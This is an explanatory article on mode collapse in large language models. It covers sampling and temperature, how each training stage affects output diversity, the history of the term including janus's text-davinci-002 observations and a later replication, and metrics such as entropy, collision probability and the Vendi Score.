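# Mode collapse in large language models, and whether goal-directed autonomous workflows reduce output diversity

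## How a language model comes to give varied or uniform answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. If a user sends the same model the same request a hundred times, the user may get a hundred different answers or nearly the same answer each time. Mode collapse means that a model's answers fall into a few kinds even though other kinds would be equally good. How varied the answers are depends on the probabilities the model learned in training and on the procedure that turns them into text.

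### From next-token probabilities to whole answers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

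Every one of those sequences has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer, so a single prompt defines a distribution over whole answers. We can't write out that distribution, but we can sample from it by sending the prompt many times and having the decoder draw each token in proportion to its probability. We can then see how the answers vary.

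Instead of sampling tokens at random, the decoder can always pick the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then produces the same answer each time, barring small numerical differences in the hardware. These identical answers don't show whether the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few answers or spread over many.

A setting called temperature covers the range between greedy decoding and plain sampling. It divides the scores by a number $T$ before softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to one. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the model gives blue a probability of 0.6, green 0.3 and red 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Blue goes from twice as likely as green to four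 times as likely. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and anything above 1 brings them closer together.

Entropy puts a number on the spread. For options with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. If one option is certain, the entropy is zero. For three options it cannot exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats, which it reaches when all three are equally likely. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a figure that is easier to picture, the number of equally likely options that would have the same spread.

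| Temperature | Blue | Green | Red | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equal options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 2.8 |

These small shifts compound over a long answer. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, and at each step the model chooses between one token with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1. At temperature 1, the chance of getting the more likely token every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At temperature 0.5, the more likely token's probability rises to about 0.988 at each step, and the chance of getting that same answer rises to about 78%.

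Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. The most common version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that the size of this set varies with the shape of the distribution. In the example above, a threshold of 0.9 keeps blue and green but removes red, so the system never produces red even though the model gave it a one in ten chance.

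A measurement of variety therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) evaluated their chat models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. When training the same models by reinforcement learning, they set both to 1.0, which leaves the model's distribution unaltered.

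### What each stage of training rewards

Sampling settings adjust the probabilities a model learned in training. Training usually runs in several stages, which do not all have the same objective. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage.

A language model is first trained to predict text. For Olmo 3, this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other writing, followed by smaller and more selective collections. At each position, the model incurs a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a certain phrase continues with "blue" in 60% of its appearances, "green" in 30% and "red" in 10%, a model that predicts exactly those shares has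 an average loss of 0.90 nats, the entropy of the distribution. A model that gave 0.9 to "blue" and 0.05 to each of the others would average 1.26 nats, because its smaller loss on "blue" would not make up for its larger losses on "green" and "red".

This stage produces a base model, which is no longer necessarily trained on raw web text alone, although the term suggests it. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of the prediction stage, to prepare the model for the training that followed. Before-and-after comparisons that use a base model as the "before" need to account for this.

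The training that follows text prediction is called post-training. Its first step is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before, except that it typically counts only the tokens of the answer, as in the training settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. SFT therefore rewards imitation. The model lowers its loss by making each token of the example answer more probable, and it gets no credit for an equally good answer worded differently unless that answer is also among the examples.

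The source of SFT examples has changed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes hiring about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and using about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. The SFT set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 holds some 2.3 million examples, and other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Some mathematics prompts appear up to sixteen times with different solutions, so the training target can still be a spread of answers to one question.

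Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better, rather than on answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues practised it, people first ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single numerical score. The language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. An answer's score no longer depended on how often people write it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF goes beyond modelling the distribution of the training text and shifts the output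 towards what human evaluators rate highly.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model under strong pressure to score well can drift into text that scores highly but makes no sense. Developers usually guard against this with a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this step, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model moves away from it. The penalty is large for an answer that the new model produces often and the reference model would almost never produce, and close to zero for an answer about as probable under both. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how a number written β sets the weight of the penalty. The larger β is, the less the model can move away from the reference model to increase its reward.

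Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler way to reach the same goal. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones while limiting how far the model moves from a reference model. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated during training. The preferences need not come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answers would generally be better.

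The last stage in the Olmo 3 sequence, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a check wherever a check exists. In mathematics a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs a set of tests, and for instructions such as a limit on length it tests whether the answer obeys them. (Ettinger and colleagues also mixed in general conversation, where another language model graded the answers between 0 and 1, so the name fits only part of what they did.)

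The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. All correct solutions receive the same reward of 1, regardless of method or elegance.

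Researchers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty in RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it, calling this common practice, and reported that training stayed stable. The OLMo 2 runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* kept it at a small weight of 0.01, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also includes it in its training objective. The sequence of training stages varies too. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 by RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or preference tuning. Two models described by their makers as "post-trained" may therefore have been trained quite differently.

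### From a single answer to an agent

So far the model has received one prompt and produced one answer. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and receiving their results. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agent Workflow*, stress that the model itself directs the process and chooses which tools to use. Around it sits a workflow: the instructions, tools, memory and tests, and the rules for keeping or discarding work. (Yu and colleagues use "workflow" more narrowly, for a process whose steps occur in a particular order.)

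Suppose a user gives a coding agent the goal of fixing a program that crashes when its input file is empty. The first model call produces a short plan and a request to open the file-reading function. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the code to the model's context. In the next call, the model outputs an edit that makes the function return an empty list, then a command to run the project's tests. One test fails because another part of the program divides by the number of rows, and the software adds the error message to the context. The model outputs a second edit and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then produces a closing summary instead of another command. The workflow is set to accept changes that pass the tests, so it keeps the result and stops.

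The sequence of actions in such a run is its trajectory: open, edit, test, edit, test, stop. Hydari and Iqbal write one round of the loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

where $S_r$ is everything the system has available at round $r$, including the goal, $Y_r$ is the text that the model generates, $A_r$ is the action that the software extracts from it, and $O_r$ is the result that comes back. The random draw happens inside $Y_r$, token by token, exactly as in a chat. But the result of the action becomes part of the input to the next round.

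If the user had pasted the function into a chat window and asked for a repair, the model would have sampled one answer from a single distribution, based on a single context. In the agent's run, each call has its own distribution, which depends on the earlier samples. If the first edit had raised a clear error message instead of returning an empty list, different tests might have failed, and the model would have continued from different evidence. Even a few tokens can make a material difference. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that is almost identical in two runs, but asks for customers whose status is "active" in one and "active" or "pending" in the other.

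Two runs can differ in wording but take the same actions, or take different actions and end with the same repair. Entropy can be computed for the wording, the actions or the final repair. If ten runs of the coding agent follow three distinct trajectories, with six runs on the first, three on the second and one on the third, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the entropy is again 0.90 nats. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, computes such figures from agent logs, using bits rather than nats (0.90 nats is about 1.30 bits). He cautions that neither a high nor a low value is good in itself. Low entropy may mean a sound routine or a rigid one, and high entropy may mean useful exploration or a failure to settle on an approach.

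Differences between runs also have causes outside the model. Web pages change, databases receive new entries and tools time out, so Hydari and Iqbal advise anyone testing whether an agent behaves the same way each time to freeze or replay its environment. Even with greedy decoding, a busy server may process a request alongside other users' requests in a way that slightly alters the token scores. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

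## What mode collapse is and what it is confused with

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer more than the task or the quality of the answers requires. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement faults that developers fail to notice, includes mode collapse among its case studies. In its account, the reward rises during training and each output scores well, so the loss of diversity is visible only when someone examines many outputs together. Anyone who claims that a model has collapsed therefore needs a sample of its answers, a baseline for comparison, and some reason to think that the missing answers were as good as the ones that remain.

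### Measuring a shortfall against a baseline

A researcher first sorts the sampled answers into kinds, and what makes two answers different in kind depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) divides tasks into eight categories according to what would make a human user see two answers as meaningfully different. Two stories, for example, can differ in plot, genre or setting. If they differ only in their adjectives, most readers would call them the same story.

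A baseline is a second distribution over the same kinds of answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the two by their collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt coincide. If a kind of answer $k$ has probability $p_k$ under the model and $q_k$ under the baseline, the collision gap is

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

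A positive gap means mode collapse, zero means the model is as varied as the baseline, and a negative gap means over-dispersion, or more variety than the baseline. The model in the earlier colour example has a collision probability of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 at temperature 1. If the baseline makes all three colours equally likely, its collision probability is 0.33, so the gap is +0.13 and the model counts as collapsed. But suppose 80% of people surveyed say blue, 15% green and 5% red. That baseline has a collision probability of about 0.67, so the same model is too varied compared with it.

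Much of the disagreement about mode collapse comes from people using different baselines. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes mode collapse as a loss of diversity during fine-tuning, which makes an earlier version of the model the baseline. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect of a training stage, but it can't be used to judge whether the earlier version had the right amount of variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, three of the four base models had median collision probabilities (the chance that two sampled answers match) between 1.6 and 2.9 times those of the reference survey answers.

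Human writers are a better baseline if the model is meant to represent a population, for example in simulated surveys. But people have habits, and a model that reproduced those habits exactly would still give most users the popular answer. For someone who wants ideas, the relevant baseline is the set of acceptable answers. Somebody then has to list those answers and decide how much weight to give obscure ones relative to obvious ones.

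We also have to distinguish lost variety from removed mistakes. Suppose a math problem has three valid solution methods, and a model gets it wrong 60% of the time, in sixty equally likely ways. The table compares this model with two versions that further training might produce.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Trial and error | Wrong | Entropy of all answers (nats) | Collision probability among correct answers |
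|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 12% | 8% | 60% | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| Mistakes removed | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Mistakes and most methods removed | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Both trained versions always answer correctly, and entropy falls sharply in both. In the version where training removed only the mistakes, the three methods keep their earlier shares of the correct answers (50%, 30% and 20%). In the other, almost all answers use algebra and the other two valid methods have nearly disappeared. Only this second case is mode collapse. Computing $p$ and $q$ over acceptable answers alone distinguishes the two cases.

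This calculation treats the three methods as equally good. If the geometric proof takes three pages and the algebra takes four lines, quality explains at least some of the concentration on algebra. Quality usually comes in degrees, so reasonable people will sometimes disagree about how much of a shortfall it explains.

### Within one prompt and across many

A model can give similar answers to different prompts as well as to repeats of the same prompt. Suppose people ask a model for stories about a hundred professions. It might write the same story every time for a given profession, but a hundred quite different stories overall. Or it might write many different stories about each profession, but end nearly all of them with a family reconciliation. Someone who asks for only one story won't notice either problem.

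*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined sameness at this larger scale, using about 1.1 million poems from 16 models in five families. The models overused a small stock of words (such as "light"), introductory phrases and rhyming pairs, and which items a model repeated depended on its family, its size and the prompt. All of the models also had a long tail of rarer poetic material. A model described as "collapsed" may therefore still be able to produce a kind of answer that it hardly ever produces by default.

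### From image generators to text-davinci-002

The term "mode collapse" predates large language models. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, and researchers first worried about modes collapsing in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were for years a leading way to generate images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. If the generator finds a few kinds of image that reliably pass as real, the basic set-up doesn't force it to produce the others. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits might produce excellent 1s and 7s but no 4s.

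A researcher writing as janus popularized the term for language models in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post based on work at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model kept producing nearly the same paragraph, which said there was no one answer, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. The base model's answers varied widely. The example was somewhat less extreme than it looked. A reader who reran the question alone found that openings leading to "there is no simple answer" had about 36% of the probability, while openings leading to a plain statement that bugs are real had around half. The first token was fairly open, but once it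 was chosen, the rest of the text was almost fixed.

Janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42. For text-davinci-002, the most likely number was 97. When janus reworded the request, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the highest face was the most likely answer. But when janus formatted the request as a Python session, the numbers came out relatively even, so the model could produce a fairly flat distribution even though ordinary questions did not elicit one.

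Was this just a lower temperature by another name? Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, thought that something close to this could explain much of what janus saw. On his account, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick with the answer it would give at temperature zero, and an increase in all of its token scores would have a similar effect. He added that the real change was obviously a little more sophisticated than that. One piece of evidence against the simple version is that multiplying every score by the same number can't change their order, and janus found that the two models' rankings of the numbers appeared uncorrelated. (Davinci was probably not the model OpenAI had started from, as janus acknowledged, but the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, typically gave very similar predictions to davinci's.)

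Janus also tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense without first becoming more varied. This can happen because a higher temperature raises the probability of all unlikely tokens, and far more of them are nonsensical than sensible. In a made-up example, the most likely token has a probability of 99.9%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.01% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one in a billion each. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still has about 97%. At 1.9 it falls to about 50%, while the nonsensical tokens together have 46% and the sensible alternatives only 4%.

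Janus became convinced that more was going on because the model returned to the same answers even after their wording was changed. In one test, janus inserted a claim that people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, then let the model continue. The model took the insertion into account for a while, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the matter to the individual. Janus called such endpoints attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for states that a system returns to after a disturbance.

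These attractors belonged to particular prompts. Christiano had told janus about a more extreme case from his time at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story led there sensibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This anecdote is secondhand, and the prompts all came from a fiction dataset, but it clearly illustrates sameness across prompts. Janus speculated that increasing pressure from a reward model might first give a model many local attractors, which then merge into one.

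### The correction and the failed replication

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Eleven days after publication, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 by RLHF, and apologised for spreading the assumption. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from the training-data supplier Scale, describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next version, text-davinci-003.

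After the correction, the observations showed instead that imitating selected examples could sharply concentrate a model's outputs. Janus still thought that RLHF could do the same, and cited the wedding parties and an OpenAI summarisation model that, after too much training against its reward model, put everything into one template and repeated the same spelling mistakes. In both cases, the model had been optimised well past the point where anyone would have released it.

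In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which tested the claim on text-davinci-003. They defined mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. The spike at 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the others.

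They also returned to janus's story prompt about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, which text-davinci-002 almost always continued by having the narrator walk out. The base model davinci behaved similarly at a temperature of 0.3. Somebody left in six of its ten continuations, three fell into repetition, and one did neither. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have mistaken an ordinary continuation for an effect of fine-tuning.

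The Conjecture researchers suggested that RLHF might narrow output less than supervised fine-tuning does, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty and supervised fine-tuning usually does not. A small KL divergence limits how far the entropy can move, but they conceded that the limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

Their results had other weaknesses, several of which they noted. They first used davinci as the base model, then switched to code-davinci-002 after readers objected, which removed their strongest example of a base model having the lowest entropy. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after they wrote the post, showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less well calibrated and lower in entropy. The same month, OpenAI began withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, so others had little chance to rerun the comparison.

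One commenter on the post had struggled to get text-davinci-003 to write kinds of poem that text-davinci-002 and davinci produced easily, and suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A story that always ends at a wedding may still have high uncertainty at each word. The commenter compared this to a grandmaster playing a weak opponent, where many moves are equally good at each turn but the result is the same. Measuring how similar whole texts are in meaning might have settled the question. A co-author of the post had tried this but gave up because the tool gave large distances between completions that looked alike. The same co-author said the post was not meant to show that janus's mode collapse results were wrong.

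The replication counts against the claim that RLHF in general makes a model favour a particular number. It doesn't show whether RLHF narrowed text-davinci-003's poems or stories, because the entropy of the model's answers when it picks a single number is very weak evidence of how varied its poems or stories are.

### Similar phenomena with similar names

Model collapse has a similar name but occurs across generations of a model, when developers train each generation on the output of the one before (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*). Rare cases drop out of the training data, and the variance of the distribution shrinks towards zero. In the standard mathematical model, adding the generated data to the original human data prevents this, but Qiao and colleagues prove that collapse can still occur if developers keep only the generated samples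 closest to some ideal. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single model trained once on human-written text.

The two can still reinforce each other, because a narrow model will produce narrow training data for its successors. Writers also often confuse them. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive stories, defines mode collapse as a generative model overfitting on a small set of samples, then cites work on training with synthetic data as a reason fears of it have grown. That definition also treats overfitting as the cause, but output can become narrow in other ways, as with the wedding parties, which came from a reward.

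Repetition loops happen within a single answer. Once a model writes a sentence, that sentence becomes more likely to come next, and the model keeps repeating it. Three of the ten base-model stories in the Conjecture test ended this way. Ten answers could each loop on a different sentence, so the set would be varied even though each answer was repetitive. A model could also produce the same well-written page every time without repeating a phrase within it. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) nevertheless uses "mode collapse" for looping and for the gradual narrowing of one long text, and proposes to treat both by damping certain self-reinforcing patterns inside the model. Even if this worked, it would not show that the model gives different answers when asked again.

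Falling entropy is harder to separate from mode collapse, because the two often occur together during reinforcement learning. In the table of solution methods above, entropy fell by more than two nats when training only removed mistakes. The wedding-party example suggests that entropy can also stay fairly high while the stories converge. A model can raise a count of distinct solutions by producing strange answers that don't work. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) recommends reporting correctness and invalid answers next to any such count.

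Different models can also resemble one another. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. It found repetition within models, with a model's ten most frequent words making up 25.5% of its output on average. It also found similarity between models, with "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" among the top thirty words in all three model families. Either can occur without the other. Two models could each repeat a different favourite joke, while two very varied models could draw on the same large stock of jokes. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* found that every model had a distinctive vocabulary even though all of them overused stock material.

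### Hard cases, and when concentration is wanted

The only correct answer to 17 × 24 is 408. The model and the baseline both have a collision probability of 1, so the gap between them is zero, and repeating the answer is not mode collapse. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* has a category for tasks like this, where uniform answers are expected. But if a teacher asks for several ways to work out the product, the methods are the kinds of answer to compare, and a model that shows only long multiplication does not give the variety requested.

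Giving the same answer every time can serve users better even when the model is uncertain. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a claim, a base model sampled at temperature 1 might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Christiano argued in a reply to janus that a model meant to help its user should instead say "probably" every time. If the 80% is accurate, always answering "yes" is right 80% of the time, while random answers are right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because some users get the less likely answer by chance. With "probably", the user also knows how much to rely on the answer.

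He thought this concentration was often, perhaps usually, what people want, and noted that users of base models commonly lower the temperature to get it. He also doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to answer "probably", and expected it to answer "yes" every time. That would be overconfidence, and the remedy is a more accurate answer, not replacing some of the yeses with noes.

Christiano listed several situations where a user does want varied outputs. The user may want to choose a favourite from a batch of completions, have the model solve a problem many times and take a majority vote, or see plausible continuations of a text. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page by the independent writer Gwern, adds the simulation of varied human populations for social science. Gwern thinks that mode collapse persists because the training that causes it often greatly improves a model's default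 answers, while the loss of variety is noticeable only across many outputs. If this is right, casual users get most of the benefit, and the loss of variety hurts people who need many answers.

When a model is asked for a random number, any single answer, such as 97, is acceptable, so bias shows only across repeated answers. If each of the 101 integers is equally likely, two answers match about 1% of the time, but if the model answers 97 with a probability of 70%, they match at least 49% of the time. Janus pointed out that people are bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person picking one should be somewhat biased too. A prompt about a fair die avoids this complication because each face is equally likely. One reader found that text-davinci-002 gave six a probability of more than 73% on such a prompt.

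A joke has no correct distribution, and quality matters more. If one joke is the funniest a model can produce, a person who asks once is best served by hearing it. But the same person needs a different joke the next day, and a comedy writer may want twenty to choose from. When researchers asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes in 2023, the same 25 made up over 90% of the answers. Those 25 are unlikely to have been the best the model could have told, so quality probably explains only a small part of the repetition.

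People who agree on everything so far may still disagree about how a model should answer a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. If the model always argued for the same side, it would put one opinion in front of millions of users. If it took a side at random in proportion to public opinion, it would match a human baseline, but each user's moral advice would depend on chance. It could also always set out the main positions and the reasons for them. Those answers would all be of the same kind, but each would include the range of views that one-sided answers cover only as a set. Whether that counts as mode collapse depends on whether a survey of positions is better than a committed argument, which is also contested. Janus's first guess about "are bugs real?" was that text-davinci-002 had learned to answer controversial questions even-handedly and was doing the same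 with a question that only looked controversial.

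## How the variety of a model's output is measured

Most evaluations of language models score answers one at a time and report the average. This can't reveal mode collapse. Suppose a judge gives each of ten different stories 8 out of 10. If the model then produces the first story ten times, the average is still 8. In general, the expected score is $\sum_y p(y)\,s(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $s(y)$ is its score. Moving probability from one answer to another with the same score leaves the sum unchanged, so a better judge or a larger sample doesn't help. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a case from Pandey (2026) in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. (That is a second-hand account, and it doesn't say how Pandey measured diversity.)

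A measure of variety has to compare answers with one another. The available measures disagree mainly about what makes two answers different.

### Differences in wording

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The simplest measure of surface diversity, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words repeat.

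Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is meant to correct for length. It is one of four measures that Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied to versions of Olmo 3. If a set contains $T$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different, then

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)}$$

The denominator is the expected number of different items in $T$ random draws from $V$ equally likely ones. Karouzos and colleagues set $V$ to the size of the model's vocabulary and average the result over n-grams of one to five tokens.

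The correction can be very small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a set of 2,000 n-grams, the denominator is about 1,980, so EAD is almost the same as plain distinct-n. Real text also repeats common words far sooner than random draws from a vocabulary would. EAD pools the n-grams of all the answers, so an answer that keeps repeating one sentence lowers the score, even if every answer repeats a different sentence.

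### Differences in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers usually use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the mean pairwise distance is

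$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Expected distance is closely related to the collision probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* generalises collision from exact matches to expected similarity, so that two answers can match in part. If two answers have similarity 1 when they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the expected distance is one minus the collision probability. In the colour example, the collision probability is 0.46, so the expected distance is 0.54.

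Mean pairwise distance is the most common embedding measure, but it has two weaknesses, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) illustrate with coloured shapes in *The Vendi Score*. One is that it barely increases with new kinds of answer once there are several. If the kinds are equally common and wholly unlike each other, the expected distance is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four, 0.875 with eight and 0.99 with a hundred.

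Mean pairwise distance also ignores whether features vary together. For example, stories might be set either at sea or in space and end either happily or sadly, with a distance of 0 between two stories that match in both features, 0.5 if they differ in one, and 1 if they differ in both. A set of two sad sea stories and two happy space stories has only two distinct stories, while a set with all four combinations has four, but the mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both sets.

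Embeddings can also miss a small change of wording that makes two texts contradict each other. For example, "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Wednesday" will usually have very similar embeddings. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the difference over both directions and all pairs, and subtract the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are mostly neutral, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

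Two unrelated stories therefore score about 1 however different they are, while two nearly identical stories can score higher if the hero's brother is dead in one and alive in the other. As Karouzos and colleagues concede, a score above 1 could mean that the model offers several points of view or that it is incoherent. NLI classifiers learn from single sentences, so the researchers compared the first sentence of one output with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If one output has an extra opening sentence, all the later sentences are matched with the wrong ones.

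### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng wanted a measure of diversity that is easier to interpret than an average distance. Ecologists describe a forest's diversity by its effective number of species, which is $e$ raised to the entropy of the species' shares. The Vendi Score applies the same idea to outputs with varying degrees of similarity, without first sorting them into categories.

The calculation starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, with ones on the diagonal because every output is identical to itself. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are never negative and add up to one, so they can stand in for the species' shares:

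$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which reflects what the outputs have in common, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which reflects how they differ. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats, which gives a score of $e^{0.325}$, or about 1.4, so the two outputs are equivalent to about 1.4 completely different ones. The score would be 2 if their similarity were 0 (eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5) and 1 if their similarity were 1 (eigenvalues 1 and 0).

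The Vendi Score also differs between the two sets of sea and space stories. It is 2.0 for the set with two stories each told twice and 2.8 for the set with all four combinations.

Using the score still requires choosing how much rare outputs should count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores with a setting $q$, called the order. The original score has order 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare items, and the infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue. In the colour example, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and no similarity between colours, order 0 gives 3, order 0.5 gives 2.7, order 1 gives 2.5 and the infinite order gives 1.7. If the model produced green every time it would have produced red, order 0 would fall to 2 while the infinite order would stay at 1.7. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring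 diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

### Counting clusters

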